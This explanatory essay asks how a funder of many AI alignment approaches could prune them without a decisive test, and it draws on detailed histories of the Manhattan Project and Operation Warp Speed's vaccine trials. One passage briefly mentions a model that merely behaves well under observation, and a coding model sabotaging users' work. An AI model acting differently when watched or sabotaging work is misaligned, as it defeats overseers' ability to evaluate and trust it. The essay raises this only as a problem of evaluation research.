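# Choosing among AI alignment methods without a decisive test: where the Manhattan Project and Operation Warp Speed comparison breaks down

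## Why is alignment research compared with the Manhattan Project and Operation Warp Speed?

AI alignment is the effort to make an AI system reliably pursue what its developers and users intend, even when nobody is checking. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) describes the field similarly in *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*, as the study of how to build AI that follows human intent, avoids harmful side effects and remains under human oversight. AISI also warns that models keep getting more capable and that current methods may not work on future models, a concern that drives much of the research.

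No method has the whole field's trust, so researchers are working on many at once. One common method is training on feedback. Human raters, or another AI model, mark answers as good or bad, and training pushes the model towards the kind of answer that scored well. The forum essay *Nobody's on the ball on AGI alignment* grants that this works pretty well for current models, but raises the standard objection that people cannot reliably supervise a system more able than they are. Some developers start instead from principles written in ordinary language, which the model learns to use to criticise and revise its own answers. Interpretability researchers try to read the computation inside a model to find out why it answers as it does. In AI-assisted oversight, people use AI systems to help supervise other AI systems, for example by having one model look for errors in another's reasoning. Some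 mathematicians and computer scientists want formal proofs that a system will stay within stated limits. ARIA's *Funded projects*, a list from a British government research agency, includes teams expert in formal verification, the branch of computer science that produces such proofs.

These are broad families, and Arb Research's *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025* catalogues the individual agendas in the field. According to the textbook from CeSIA, a French AI safety centre, OpenAI's former "Superalignment" plan was to build AI slightly better than people at research and have it work out how to align its successors.

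A funder who cannot tell which approach will work can pay for several. A portfolio is a set of approaches funded together by someone who can add, cut and combine them, and each approach in it is a bet. Pruning means ending or shrinking support for an approach based on the evidence so far. Pruning is easiest with a decisive test, which is a trial that can be run before full use and whose result informed people on all sides accept as showing whether an approach achieves the goal.

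### The two projects

The Manhattan Project was the wartime programme in which the United States, with Britain and Canada, built the first atomic bombs. It began in 1942 and cost $2 billion. *Five Ways AI Is Not Like the Manhattan Project* (Martin and Halina, 2019) puts that at about $30 billion in 2019 dollars. An article in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2022) gives the project's scale as 0.4% of US gross domestic product in 1944. Most of the money went on engineering. The project had to separate scarce uranium-235 from the much more common uranium-238, manufacture enough plutonium, and find a new way to detonate it, because the simple bomb design that suited uranium would not work with plutonium. Its managers pursued both materials in parallel, and within three years they had two types of working weapon. The first explosion, the Trinity test, took place in New Mexico in July 1945.

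Operation Warp Speed was a public-private partnership that the US government launched in May 2020 to speed up the development, manufacture and distribution of COVID-19 vaccines, treatments and diagnostics. Its initial budget of about $10 billion later grew. The government backed six vaccine candidates that used several technologies, and it paid for factories and doses before anyone knew which candidates would protect people. Researchers then used large controlled trials to find out, and the first vaccines reached the public before the end of 2020.

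The comparison appeals to people worried about alignment because both projects faced a deadline and uncertainty about which method would work, and both spent heavily on several methods at once under a single management. According to Arb Research's figures, safety teams make up less than 5% of staff at each of the five large AI companies it compares.

### Who wants a Manhattan Project for alignment

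Samuel Hammond, an economist at a Washington think tank, set out the most detailed plan in the Foundation for American Innovation's *A Manhattan Project for AI Safety* (2023). Hammond wanted the project to do five things:

- bring the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind together to disclose their plans in confidence and agree on safety protocols
- build government-owned data centres with an "air gap", that is, no connection to outside networks
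- compel the companies to collaborate on alignment research, and to train and test risky models in secure facilities
- give outside scientists testbeds for studying the insides of large models
- provide a platform on which the government could train models for its own use

Part of Hammond's case rests on a market failure. Interpretability is laborious, few researchers have unrestricted access to large models, and companies have little reason to spend hundreds of millions of dollars on models that give up performance to be easier to understand. As an illustration, Hammond cites an OpenAI study that used GPT-4 to try to explain every neuron in GPT-2, a much smaller model from 2019. Of 307,200 neurons, only about 1,000 had explanations that accounted for 80% or more of what they did.

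The plan includes more than the alignment work its title suggests. Hammond also wants the government to build models far more powerful than private companies can afford, including some that may be dangerous, to learn what such models can do years before the market produces them. Hammond hopes for early warning and does not expect anyone to perfect a superintelligence in a laboratory. A controlled experiment might catch a system acting with hostility, which would give firm grounds for shutting the whole enterprise down. Hammond writes much less about the opposite case, in which the system behaves well and somebody has to decide whether an alignment method is the reason.

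Judd Rosenblatt's commentary in the Las Vegas Review-Journal, *How Trump can make AI safe*, comes closer to asking for a portfolio. Rosenblatt wants a "Manhattan Project-style initiative" that would massively increase funding for neglected, long-shot approaches to alignment and pursue several unconventional directions at once, to raise the odds that one succeeds. Rosenblatt too mixes the aims, asking the project to prioritise AI capabilities alongside alignment and arguing that the best alignment research improves both. Rosenblatt also has a commercial interest, as head of AE Studio, a company that offers alignment research to government under contract, though that does not make the argument wrong. But the column does not address how anyone would know which approaches had worked.

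Others have made the same appeal more briefly. Salon's *Why we need a Manhattan Project for AI safety* (2023) proposed a "San Francisco Project" with the Manhattan Project's wartime mandate, directed at the technical problem of building safe AI. A forum proposal, *Funding the AI alignment institute, a Manhattan project scale for AI alignment*, imagined an institute with hundreds to thousands of researchers and enough computing power to match the big companies. The institute would also slow down risky work by hiring away the people who do it. The most cautious of these pieces, the March 2022 forum post *Manhattan project for aligned AI*, argues that such a project would first need a fairly small set of shared concepts and a broad roadmap, and that without a common understanding of the problem even very large sums of money would not be enough.

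All of these differ from the more prominent calls for a crash programme to build advanced AI. In 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, made such a programme its top recommendation. AI Frontiers' *Why Racing to Artificial Superintelligence Would Undermine America's National Security* quotes its call for a "Manhattan Project-like program" for "racing to and acquiring" artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can match people across most intellectual work. Energy Secretary Chris Wright called the AI race "Manhattan Project 2" in February 2025 (Gibbons, 2026, *The Manhattan Project Mindset*). Eric Schmidt, Alexandr Wang of the data company Scale AI and Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety all warned that treating the race this way could backfire (Nolan, 2025, *Former Google CEO Eric Schmidt sounds the alarm over a 'Manhattan Project'*).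 Large sums of public money are also going into applying AI to science. Federal agencies have committed over $5 billion to the Genesis Mission, which uses AI to accelerate research across 278 projects (Stan, 2026, *White House steers $5 billion toward AI research*).

Warp Speed has also been a model for building AI. In the Washington Examiner's *We need an Operation Warp Speed for AI* (2025), the economist Sebastien Laye argued for a partnership to produce an AI researcher that could compress ten years of progress into one. He wanted the government to set clear definitions, objectives, benchmarks and tests first, and only then fund a few ambitious projects and coordinate computing power. This plan is at least plausible for a machine that speeds up research, because people can measure how fast the research goes. A government that tried the same plan for alignment would have trouble setting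 those definitions and tests.

### The nearest existing portfolio

No alignment programme on the scale of either megaproject exists. The closest in form is the Alignment Project, a fund that the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) launched in July 2025 with over £15 million from governments, companies and philanthropists. By February 2026, when it announced its first grants, the fund had grown to £27 million, including £5.6 million from OpenAI. According to its website, *The Alignment Project*, the first round awarded over £27 million to more than 60 projects, in grants of £50,000 to £1 million. Some researchers also receive computing power and advice from AISI's staff. The Manhattan Project cost roughly 700 to 900 times as much as the fund, depending on whether its cost in today's money is taken from Hammond ($24 billion) or from Martin and Halina.

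The fund defines its scope by two questions in the UK AI Security Institute's *Our priority research areas*: how to prevent AI systems from carrying out dangerous actions even when they may attempt them, and how to design systems that do not attempt them. Within that scope, the fund supports a very wide range of work. LawZero, a non-profit founded by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, is developing an AI in which one component proposes hypotheses and another checks them, using ordinary language so that people can follow the exchange. The economists Dirk Bergemann and Stephen Morris are applying the theory of incentives and information to the rules around deployed systems. The physicists Eva Silverstein and Surya Ganguli are testing a training algorithm whose results follow a known probability distribution, which might make it easier to predict what kind of model training will produce.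 It is hard to imagine one experiment that could compare all three.

OpenAI gave the classic argument for such breadth when it announced its contribution. In a statement quoted in Business Today's *OpenAI commits $7.5 million to independent AI alignment research fund*, the company reasons that fundamental breakthroughs may change the shape of the alignment problem, so it is worth supporting research that would still matter if today's dominant methods fail to scale. This argument supports funding many approaches but doesn't help funders decide when to drop one.

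AISI's selection process shows what a funder can judge in advance. AISI received more than 800 applications from 466 institutions in 42 countries. It assessed each for relevance, feasibility, innovation, actionability and the strength of the team, and shortlisted 101. The shortlisted applicants then worked with AISI on their plans, their budgets and their account of how the research would lead to safer AI, before expert reviewers and a moderation board examined the full proposals. These criteria all concern a project's promise, as is normal for research grants. To decide later which of the 60 winners to drop, AISI would need evidence about whether their methods work.

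No second round has followed so far. In its February press release, *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK's international coalition to safeguard AI development*, the UK government promised one for the summer of 2026. According to the fund's site, a similar programme in 2026 is now unlikely, though AISI expects to run other academic grant schemes.

More money has since gone to a single organisation. Resolution's *Announcing our $160M grant from Coefficient Giving* describes a grant from a large philanthropic funder for a "portfolio of interacting research areas" in alignment. The base grant is $108 million, and another $52 million depends on hiring success and computing needs. A funder can check these conditions, which concern what goes into the research. Resolution is also betting on mathematical theory, partly because it believes theorists have more sources of ground truth (correct answers to check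 a result against) than researchers who try to raise scores on experimental measures. This argument has some merit because a proof can be checked, but a valid proof doesn't establish that the theorem describes the AI system a company eventually deploys.

### An early objection

In 2019, before most of these proposals existed, Martin and Halina gave five reasons to doubt the analogy. Two matter most to someone choosing among research bets. First, physicists in 1942 could draw on about half a century of atomic and nuclear physics, and a crash programme would be a much riskier investment in a field whose principles are unknown or in flux. Second, the bomb was a well-defined goal. They wrote that after the Trinity test everyone at the Manhattan Project knew they had succeeded, whereas researchers do not even agree on how they would recognise genuine AGI. They compared this with the study of animal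 minds, where scientists have long struggled to agree on what counts as general intelligence or as a fair test of it. They allowed that narrow AI is different, because a program for chess or facial recognition usually has an unambiguous standard to meet, often the performance of the best human.

*Rethinking the Global AI Race* (2025), from the Washington security think tank CNAS, still makes a version of this objection. It argues that AI is "not a discrete project with a clear endpoint," unlike a nuclear weapon or a moon landing.

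Both pieces are about building and using AI, though, and applying the point to alignment needs further argument. Alignment might be easier in one way, because a funder could set aside the dispute over general intelligence and ask for something narrower, much as Martin and Halina's exception for narrow AI would suggest. An example is a coding model that never sabotages its users' work. But alignment also looks harder to assess. People who disagree about the definition of AGI can still see what a system is able to do by using it, whereas a well-aligned model and one that merely behaves well under observation may get the same test results.

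Some people think the lack of a decisive test invalidates the whole comparison, while others think a competent manager could work around it. If someone funded many alignment approaches at once, on the scale of the Manhattan Project or Operation Warp Speed, how would they decide which to keep without a test explosion or clinical trial result?

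## How did the Manhattan Project choose among its approaches, and what did Trinity settle?

The managers of the Manhattan Project had to work out how to obtain material that would explode and how to build a bomb around it. Both tasks depended on neutrons. When a neutron splits an atom of uranium-235 or plutonium, the atom releases energy and more neutrons, which can split further atoms. This chain reaction keeps itself going only in a lump above a certain size, the critical mass, because a smaller lump loses too many neutrons through its surface. A bomb therefore has to keep its material below the critical point until it is used, then take it past that point very quickly.

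Most of the money went to obtaining the fissile material. Uranium-235 makes up only about 0.7% of natural uranium, and chemistry cannot separate it from the rest because both are the same element. By 1941, scientists had identified seven possible separation methods, according to *The strategy of parallel approaches in projects with unforeseeable uncertainty* (Lenfle, 2011), a management study based on the published histories. Plutonium, which Glenn Seaborg's team discovered that year, offered a second route. A nuclear reactor could make it from ordinary uranium, and chemists could then extract it. But nobody had yet built a working reactor, and almost nothing was known about plutonium.

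### Five horses

In early 1942 James Conant described the options as five horses in a race. Conant, a chemist, oversaw the programme for Vannevar Bush, the head of US wartime research. Lenfle takes all five to be methods of separating uranium, but the Department of Energy's *Office of Scientific Research and Development* describes three as separation methods and the other two as types of reactor for making plutonium. The electromagnetic method used magnets to bend a beam of uranium atoms so that lighter and heavier atoms landed in different places. Gaseous diffusion forced uranium gas through porous barriers, which the lighter molecules cross slightly faster. The third method spun the gas in a centrifuge.

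Conant first planned to push all five methods until 1 July 1942, by which time he hoped a front runner would begin to emerge. If the electromagnetic method could produce grams of uranium-235 a day by then, work on the others might slow down or stop. By May none had taken the lead, and Conant wrote to Bush that the five looked equally promising but that unforeseen delays might separate them by six months or a year. Anyone who discarded some of them now might be "betting on the slower horse unconsciously". He worried more that a method would arrive late than that it would fail. Gosling's official history, *The Manhattan Project*, records that on 23 May the programme's section leaders recommended pushing every method as fast as possible.

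The cuts began that autumn. The executive committee for the research considered pursuing only the electromagnetic method, which the physicist Ernest Lawrence was developing at Berkeley, until Conant talked its members out of it. In late October Conant told Bush that the centrifuge was the "weakest horse" and could be dropped, although the Nuclear Museum describes the process of ending it as long and bitter. That left the electromagnetic method and gaseous diffusion for uranium, with plutonium as a backup. General Leslie Groves, the Army engineer who had taken charge of the project in September, thought time mattered more than money, and his rule for choosing between a good method and a promising one was to build both.

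Another method, thermal diffusion, was not among the contenders. It used the tendency of lighter and heavier molecules in a liquid to separate between a hot surface and a cold one. Philip Abelson was working on it for the Navy, but according to *More Uranium Research*, he had few positive results in the first half of 1942 and had lost all contact with the main programme.

### An estimate good to a factor of ten

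Groves made these commitments without knowing even roughly how much material a bomb would need. On 5 October 1942 he asked scientists at the University of Chicago how accurate their estimate was, expecting them to say within 25% or 50%. They said it was good to within a factor of ten, so if they estimated a hundred pounds of plutonium, the right figure could be anywhere from ten pounds to a thousand. Groves compared himself to a caterer who has to be ready for anything between ten guests and a thousand. After a long discussion he concluded that nobody could yet give him a better number, and he went ahead with the factories even though he could not plan their size.

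When the Los Alamos laboratory began work on the bomb in April 1943, no experiment had confirmed that one was feasible. *Manhattan District History* (Hawkins, Truslow and Smith, 1961), the laboratory's official record, lists three possibilities that could still have ruled out an efficient explosion, though it describes this as extremely unlikely: fast neutrons might release fewer new neutrons than slow ones did, the delay between one fission and the next might be too long, or plutonium might release too few neutrons. In July 1943, in the first experiment completed at Los Alamos, physicists used a barely visible speck of plutonium to show that it released somewhat more neutrons per fission than uranium-235. The decision to build the huge plutonium plant at Hanford, in Washington State, had come before that result.

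During this period the project spent money on approaches before it had much evidence for them, then used measurements to narrow the options. One of the first to lose favor was a bomb made of uranium hydride, a compound of uranium and hydrogen. Hydrogen slows neutrons, and the design depended on slower neutrons being much better at splitting uranium. Physicists measured how readily uranium-235 splits across a wide range of neutron energies and found that the pattern that would have made the hydride efficient did not exist. The same experiments made a bomb of plain uranium metal look better. The measurements showed that the hydride bomb was a poor choice without a test explosion, and after the spring of 1944 work on it continued only at low priority.

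### The plutonium crisis of 1944

Los Alamos also worked on several bomb designs at once. The favourite was the gun, which fires one piece of uranium or plutonium down a barrel into another. Most of the effort went into a plutonium gun, because it was harder to design and a successful design would need only minor changes to work with uranium. A small group worked on a backup, the implosion bomb, in which explosives around a ball of plutonium squeeze it from all sides until it is dense enough to sustain a chain reaction. In late 1943 the mathematician John von Neumann suggested using larger charges to make the implosion much faster, and by the end of that year implosion had the same priority as the gun. A third, even smaller group studied the hydrogen bomb, which J. Robert Oppenheimer, the laboratory's director, did not expect to have during the war.

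The gun's weakness was the time it took to bring the two pieces together. If a stray neutron starts the chain reaction before they meet, the material blows itself apart before much of it has reacted. The more stray neutrons there are, the faster the gun has to be. The plutonium gun already needed a speed of about 3,000 feet per second, close to the upper limit of standard gun design.

Stray neutrons in plutonium have two main sources. Plutonium gives off alpha particles, which knock neutrons out of light-element impurities. Chemists could deal with this by purifying the metal, although they had to get three elements below one part in a million. The other source is spontaneous fission, in which plutonium atoms split on their own, and chemical purification can't prevent it. The first samples, made in a cyclotron (a particle accelerator) at Berkeley, had a spontaneous fission rate low enough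 for the gun to work.

Plutonium made in a reactor undergoes much heavier neutron bombardment than plutonium made in a cyclotron, and some of its atoms absorb an extra neutron and turn from plutonium-239 into plutonium-240. Seaborg had warned that this was likely, and theorists at Los Alamos had also come to expect it, partly because of measurements made for the hydride bomb. In April 1944 the laboratory received its first samples from the pilot reactor at Oak Ridge, Tennessee, and found a rate of spontaneous fission five times that of the cyclotron plutonium. Bernstein (2007) points out that a high rate was expected, but the amount of plutonium-240 the reactor had made was a surprise.

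The physicists repeated their measurements until July and kept getting the same result. Two rules of thumb from Hawkins and colleagues explain why better engineering could not have made the gun work. The time available to bring the pieces together is inversely proportional to the number of stray neutrons, and a gun's weight rises with the square of its speed. Five times as many stray neutrons would therefore require a gun five times as fast and about twenty-five times as heavy, inside a bomb that an aircraft had to carry. The alternative was to remove the plutonium-240, but that required another large separation plant, and there was no time to build one. According to the Department of Energy, the project gave up the plutonium gun on 17 July 1944.

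This was the most important decision to drop an approach in the whole project. It put the entire investment in Hanford at risk, and it rested on neutron counts from small samples. In a letter to Groves the next day, which Lenfle quotes, Oppenheimer noted that the results were new and that the laboratory might have misinterpreted them. He wanted the laboratory to start winding down the purification work at once, but to remain able to resume it at any point in the next month with a delay of no more than a month. No essential people or equipment were to leave during that time.

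Oppenheimer then took about two weeks to reorganise Los Alamos around implosion. He created one new division to study how an implosion behaves and another to develop the explosives. Implosion looked like a long shot at the time, but it was the only remaining way to use the plutonium. In August Groves gave the Army's chief of staff a new timetable. He promised a uranium gun bomb by 1 August 1945, and said implosion bombs would be ready in the spring of that year only if experiments went well.

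### Bringing back a discarded method

The uranium work was also in trouble. By the spring of 1944, both separation methods were behind schedule and neither had enriched uranium sufficiently. For a few months, the project had no bomb design that suited its plutonium and too little enriched uranium for the design it had.

In June 1944 Oppenheimer suggested to Groves that they look again at Abelson's thermal diffusion. It could not enrich uranium to weapons grade, so it had been a poor candidate while the managers wanted one method to do the whole job. Oppenheimer proposed using it only for a slight first enrichment and feeding the product into the other plants. Groves appointed a committee to examine Abelson's work, then hired an engineering firm to build 21 copies of the Navy's experimental plant in 90 days.

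Production began in early 1945. At first the slightly enriched uranium went straight to the electromagnetic plant. In February the committee in charge of production worked out that the best order was thermal diffusion, then gaseous diffusion, then electromagnetic separation, and the gaseous diffusion plant's performance confirmed this in April. According to *Lessons from the Development of the Atomic Bomb* (Ord, 2022), this order was best because each process was most efficient at a different level of enrichment.

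Lenfle builds his main argument on this episode. Earlier writers on parallel research, starting with the economist Richard Nelson in 1959, had used the Manhattan Project as their model for running several options and then picking the best. Lenfle shows that in 1944 its managers also moved people from one approach to another, added an approach they had earlier passed over, and combined supposed rivals into a single process. Combining them was easy, he explains, because all three plants produced the same substance at different levels of enrichment, so one plant could use another's product without changing its own machinery. Research methods that have less in common may not combine as easily.

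The benefit may have been smaller than Lenfle suggests. He writes that feeding the electromagnetic plant in this way very probably saved the uranium route, while the Department of Energy estimates that the thermal diffusion plant sped up the delivery of weapons-grade uranium by about a week. Both claims can be true if most of the gain came from linking the two larger plants, but then thermal diffusion itself contributed only modestly. Groves was also able to revive the method partly through luck, because Abelson's work had survived while the Navy was paying for it separately.

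### What Trinity tested

At the start, theory helped less with implosion than with any other part of the project. *Experimenting in the Unknown*, Gillier's summary of research with Lenfle, explains that nobody had ever planned such a weapon, so there was no theory of how one would work. Early experimenters mostly set off explosives to see what happened. When they photographed metal cylinders collapsing, they saw jets of material shooting ahead of the rest. One suggestion was that the jets were an optical illusion, but they were a serious problem because an implosion has to be almost perfectly symmetrical. In the autumn of 1944, hope was so low that Oppenheimer's laboratory assigned a division to investigate even an alternative that seemed unlikely to work.

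The most promising solution was a set of explosive lenses, charges shaped to bend the blast into a wave converging on the centre. A lens was first tested in November 1944. Nobody had yet tested the lenses at full scale when a conference at Los Alamos, with Groves present, met at the end of February 1945. To meet a July deadline, the conference chose the lens design and stopped most work on other forms of implosion. A team at the California Institute of Technology later took on a standby programme.

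Over the next few months the laboratory studied small implosions with X-rays, magnetic sensors, electrical contacts and radioactive tracers. Some measured densities and shock speeds were lower than predicted, and the theorists lowered their forecasts a little. But they still could not check their whole theory of the bomb's efficiency without a nuclear explosion. Oppenheimer asked for a full test. Groves was reluctant because of the cost, but agreed.

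The Trinity test on 16 July 1945 showed that the implosion design worked, though many people at the laboratory had prepared themselves for a disappointing result. It also showed that the theorists had underestimated the yield. In June they had predicted the equivalent of 5,000 to 13,000 tons of TNT, and the official figure after the test was 17,000 tons. They could reproduce this figure by using a measurement from the test and dropping some pessimistic assumptions. Hawkins and colleagues nevertheless warn that the close agreement hid unsolved problems, including the effect of radiation on the explosion, which the calculation left out.

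Trinity was therefore a decisive test of only the implosion design, which was used again at Nagasaki on 9 August. It did not compare that design with any other. The uranium gun bomb destroyed Hiroshima on 6 August without any earlier nuclear test of its design. Hawkins and colleagues write that its designers were more certain it would work than they were about the implosion bomb before Trinity.

They had several reasons for this confidence:

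- The gun group had tested the components at reduced and full scale, and crews had dropped trial versions from aircraft.
- Emilio Segrè's measurements in December 1943 had shown that the two pieces of uranium did not need to come together as fast as physicists had thought, and that the uranium could be less pure. Gosling's *The Manhattan Project* describes this as an additional cushion.
- Physicists had placed a neutron source inside spheres of uranium-235 and counted the neutrons that came out. The counts agreed closely with calculation, and by using larger and larger spheres the physicists could estimate the critical mass very accurately.
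- A separate experiment with a model of the gun checked the predicted performance, including the chance of a fizzle.
- Shortly before the bomb's uranium parts left for the Pacific, the laboratory brought the actual pieces to the critical point and confirmed the calculations again.

Scarcity probably mattered too. Groves's timetable allowed for one uranium bomb by August 1945 and only one or two more by the end of the year, so a full test would have used up months of production.

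### Why early measurements could decide so much

The Manhattan Project made almost all of its choices among approaches before Trinity, contrary to the usual story that it tried everything and used the test to pick the best. Physical measurements led it to abandon the plutonium gun and set aside the hydride bomb. It dropped most of the other options because of calculations, engineering judgement or the schedule. By the time of the test in July 1945, no competing designs remained.

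Physicists could end the plutonium gun programme over a neutron count because they accepted every step of the reasoning from the count to the bomb's failure. Plutonium atoms split spontaneously at the same rate in a tiny sample as in a bomb, so physicists could use the sample to calculate how many stray neutrons to expect from a full charge. That number determined how fast the pieces of plutonium had to come together, and gun designers knew what speeds they could reach. Oppenheimer doubted the measurement for a while, but he accepted what it would mean if it was right. Ruling out alignment approaches this way would require an equally trusted theory linking a measurement on today's models to a later system's behaviour in use.

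How much the Manhattan Project needed a final test depended on how far its scientists could trust their predictions, and some predictions were much better than others. The Los Alamos theorists predicted the critical mass of the laboratory's first small reactor almost exactly, but admitted that they had been lucky. They missed the critical size of experimental uranium hydride assemblies by about 50%. They did far better with uranium metal, the material in the gun bomb. This largely explains why the laboratory was willing to use the gun bomb untested but was unwilling to do the same with implosion.

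The managers dropped the centrifuge because the machines kept running into practical problems, although no law of physics ruled the method out. They had to guess whether engineers could solve these problems in time. Ord reports that small teams in the Soviet Union and the United States got centrifuges working after the war with fairly minor changes, all based on existing techniques, and that the method became about 50 times more efficient than the others. He thinks the wartime teams settled on a basic design too early and then only adjusted it. No one can know whether a better design would have been ready by 1945. Trinity could not have shown that dropping the centrifuge was a mistake, because a successful explosion does not test the methods the builders abandoned.

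## How did Operation Warp Speed choose among its vaccines, and what did the trials settle?

In late April 2020 Jim Greenwood, a former congressman who had run the biotechnology industry's trade association, phoned Moncef Slaoui, who had led vaccine research at GlaxoSmithKline. Greenwood asked whether something like the Manhattan Project could produce a COVID-19 vaccine quickly, as Slaoui recalled in Milken Institute's *Conversations with Mike Milken* (2020). By mid-May Slaoui was the scientific head of Operation Warp Speed. The program's goal was to produce a vaccine in one year. The fastest until then, for mumps, had taken four years, according to ANCOR's *What you need to know about Covid-19 vaccine trials* (2022).

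### Eight places, six vaccines

Government scientists began by sifting more than 70 candidates. As General Gustave Perna, who ran the programme with Slaoui, told the Senate in *Statement by General Gustave F. Perna* (2021), a candidate needed:

- strong data from the laboratory, animals or early human trials suggesting that it would be safe and effective
- a good chance of entering a large trial quickly, while the virus was still spreading, and giving a result within months
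- a manufacturing process that could reliably make more than 100 million doses by mid-2021
- one of the four technologies that the team thought most likely to work

Half of this list has little to do with whether a vaccine would protect anyone. Warp Speed would not choose even a good vaccine if it would arrive late, be available only in small amounts, or miss the deadline for the decisive test.

All four technologies train the immune system to recognise part of the virus, usually the spike protein that it uses to enter cells. An mRNA vaccine carries genetic instructions for making the spike, wrapped in a tiny droplet of fat. Vector vaccines deliver the instructions inside a harmless virus, and the two vector technologies differ in whether that virus can reproduce. A protein vaccine contains the spike itself, plus an ingredient that strengthens the immune response. Regulators had already licensed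 protein vaccines against other diseases, such as hepatitis B.

Slaoui wanted two vaccines on each technology, to hedge against failure, delay and poor execution. Perna added that different technologies might suit different groups, such as older adults or children. In August 2020, Slaoui and Hepburn's *Developing Safe and Effective Covid Vaccines* (2020) described a portfolio of eight vaccines, six of them already announced. In a passage quoted in Guts and Growth's *Operation Warp Speed Strategy*, they expected the other two to enter trials soon. But *Operation Warp Speed* (2021), by Congress's auditors at the GAO, lists only six candidates on three technologies in January 2021. The places for vector vaccines that can reproduce were still empty. All six vaccines also used the same spike protein, so they could have failed together despite their different technologies.

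The managers did very little to narrow the list after choosing the six vaccines. Their early spending on factories and doses resembled Groves's decision to build several uranium plants at once. The government had committed about $13 billion to vaccines by the end of 2020. It also drew on mature science. Slaoui credited the speed to more than ten years of earlier work on the parts that mRNA vaccines share. He compared an mRNA vaccine to a tape recorder, in which 99% of the machine stays the same and only the tape changes.

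### How the trials measured protection

The Moderna trial illustrates the method. According to the FDA, the US medicines regulator, researchers at 99 American sites randomly assigned 30,351 adults to two groups of almost equal size. One group received two injections of the vaccine 28 days apart, and the other received a placebo. Random assignment makes the groups alike on average, even in ways nobody has measured. Neither the participants nor the staff who assessed them knew who had received the vaccine, so this knowledge could not affect how participants behaved or how doctors diagnosed them. Participants then lived their ordinary lives, exposed to the same virus as everyone else.

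Anyone who developed symptoms came in for a swab. The researchers counted a case if the person had a positive laboratory test and either two general symptoms, such as fever and headache, or one respiratory sign, such as a cough. The illness had to begin at least 14 days after the second dose, in someone with no evidence of earlier infection.

The efficacy of a vaccine is the proportion of cases it prevents:

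efficacy = 1 − (rate of cases in the vaccine group ÷ rate of cases in the placebo group)

In Pfizer and BioNTech's trial, 8 of 17,411 vaccinated people fell ill with COVID-19, compared with 162 of 17,511 in the placebo group, according to *Review of Covid-19 vaccine clinical trials*. These rates are 0.046% and 0.925%. The first is about 5% of the second, so the efficacy is 95%. *Comprehensive Highlights of the Universal Efforts towards the Development of COVID-19 Vaccine* explains that the published calculation used cases per 1,000 person-years to allow for differences in how long people were in the trial, but this makes almost no difference with groups this similar. Fewer than one in 2,000 vaccinated people fell ill during the trial, so 95% efficacy does not mean that 5% of them did.

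The FDA had set the pass mark in June 2020, in guidance reprinted in its *Development, authorization and licensure of vaccines to prevent COVID-19* (2020). The estimated efficacy had to be at least 50%, and the lower end of its confidence interval (roughly, the range of values that fit the data) had to be above 30%. The second condition stops a vaccine from passing by luck in a small trial. If there were 10 cases in the vaccine group and 20 in an equally large placebo group, the estimate would be 50%, but by a standard approximation the interval would run from about −7% to 77%, so the vaccine might do nothing. With 50 cases against 100, the estimate would be the same, but the interval would narrow to between about 30% and 64%, on the edge of passing. Pfizer's interval was 90.3% to 97.6%.

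The FDA could have chosen a threshold other than 50%. Some vaccine experts thought it too low and others too demanding, according to Heidt, in *FDA to Require 50 Percent Efficacy for COVID-19 Vaccines*. The FDA later replaced the fixed number with a requirement that companies justify their estimates, according to a note in Pink Sheet's *COVID-19 Vaccine Should Demonstrate At Least 50% Effectiveness, US FDA Says*. But the agency published the 50% figure four weeks before the first large trials began on 27 July, so nobody could set the threshold to suit a result.

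Each trial ended after a set number of cases, so a larger trial finished sooner. Slaoui put the FDA's usual minimum for a new vaccine at 6,000 people, while Warp Speed's trials had 30,000 or more. An independent board of clinicians and statisticians oversaw them and could examine the results early. Pfizer ran its trial without Warp Speed's support and had its own board. Each additional analysis increases the risk that a vaccine that falls short will pass by chance, so Moderna planned its early analyses in advance, at 53 and 106 cases, with a final one at 151. The FDA wanted the same pass mark at every analysis and statistics that accounted for the number of analyses.

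Infections rose so fast in autumn 2020 that the first interim analysis of Moderna's vaccine trial already included 95 cases, according to Healio's *COVID-19 vaccine developed by Moderna, NIH gets FDA review date* (2020). The estimated efficacy was 94.5%. The final analysis two weeks later included 196 cases, 11 in the vaccine group and 185 in the placebo group, for an estimated efficacy of 94.1%.

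### What happened to the candidates

| Vaccine | Technology | Large trial began | Efficacy against symptomatic COVID-19 | First US authorisation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pfizer-BioNTech | mRNA | July 2020 | 95% | December 2020 |
| Moderna | mRNA | July 2020 | 94% | December 2020 |
| AstraZeneca | Vector | August 2020 | 76% | None |
| Janssen (Johnson & Johnson) | Vector | September 2020 | 66% (one dose) | February 2021 |
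| Novavax | Protein | December 2020 | 90% | July 2022 |
| Sanofi-GSK | Protein | May 2021 | 58% | None |

These percentages are a poor guide to which vaccine was best. Each trial compared one vaccine with a placebo, and the trials ran at different times and in different countries. Janssen's, for instance, included South Africa and Brazil, where new variants were spreading. Warp Speed had persuaded the companies to use similar definitions and laboratory tests, but it decided against a single trial with a shared placebo group, partly because the candidates would not be ready at the same time. The lack of a direct comparison mattered little to its managers, because they needed enough vaccine that worked and could use several vaccines at once.

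The trials could not make the doses arrive faster. In May 2020 Slaoui predicted a few hundred million doses by the end of the year, which BioCentury judged too optimistic by an order of magnitude. According to Perna, just over 20 million had been delivered by then.

Developers also made important choices before the large trials, with much less evidence. Pfizer and BioNTech started with four mRNA candidates and chose one. *COVID-19 vaccine development* describes an early trial of two of them, with only 12 vaccinated people in each group. Both candidates produced plenty of antibodies, and the chosen one had milder side effects. The companies then tested it in a trial of more than 43,000 people.

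At this stage, in December 2020, Sanofi and GSK announced a delay after their vaccine produced too few antibodies in older volunteers, probably because the doses contained too little of the protein. They changed the formula and started again, which explains their late entry in the table. Merck had been working on two vaccines based on vectors that can reproduce, the technology missing from the portfolio. It dropped both in January 2021, after volunteers in early trials showed weaker immune responses than people who had recovered from COVID-19.

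These decisions were sensible, but they rested on the assumption, not yet tested in this disease, that a weak antibody response meant weak protection. In its June guidance, the FDA described knowledge of which immune responses predicted protection as "limited and evolving". Early immune data were probably a better reason to drop a vaccine than to approve one, because a vaccine that produces little immune response is unlikely to give much protection, while a strong response is only a promising sign.

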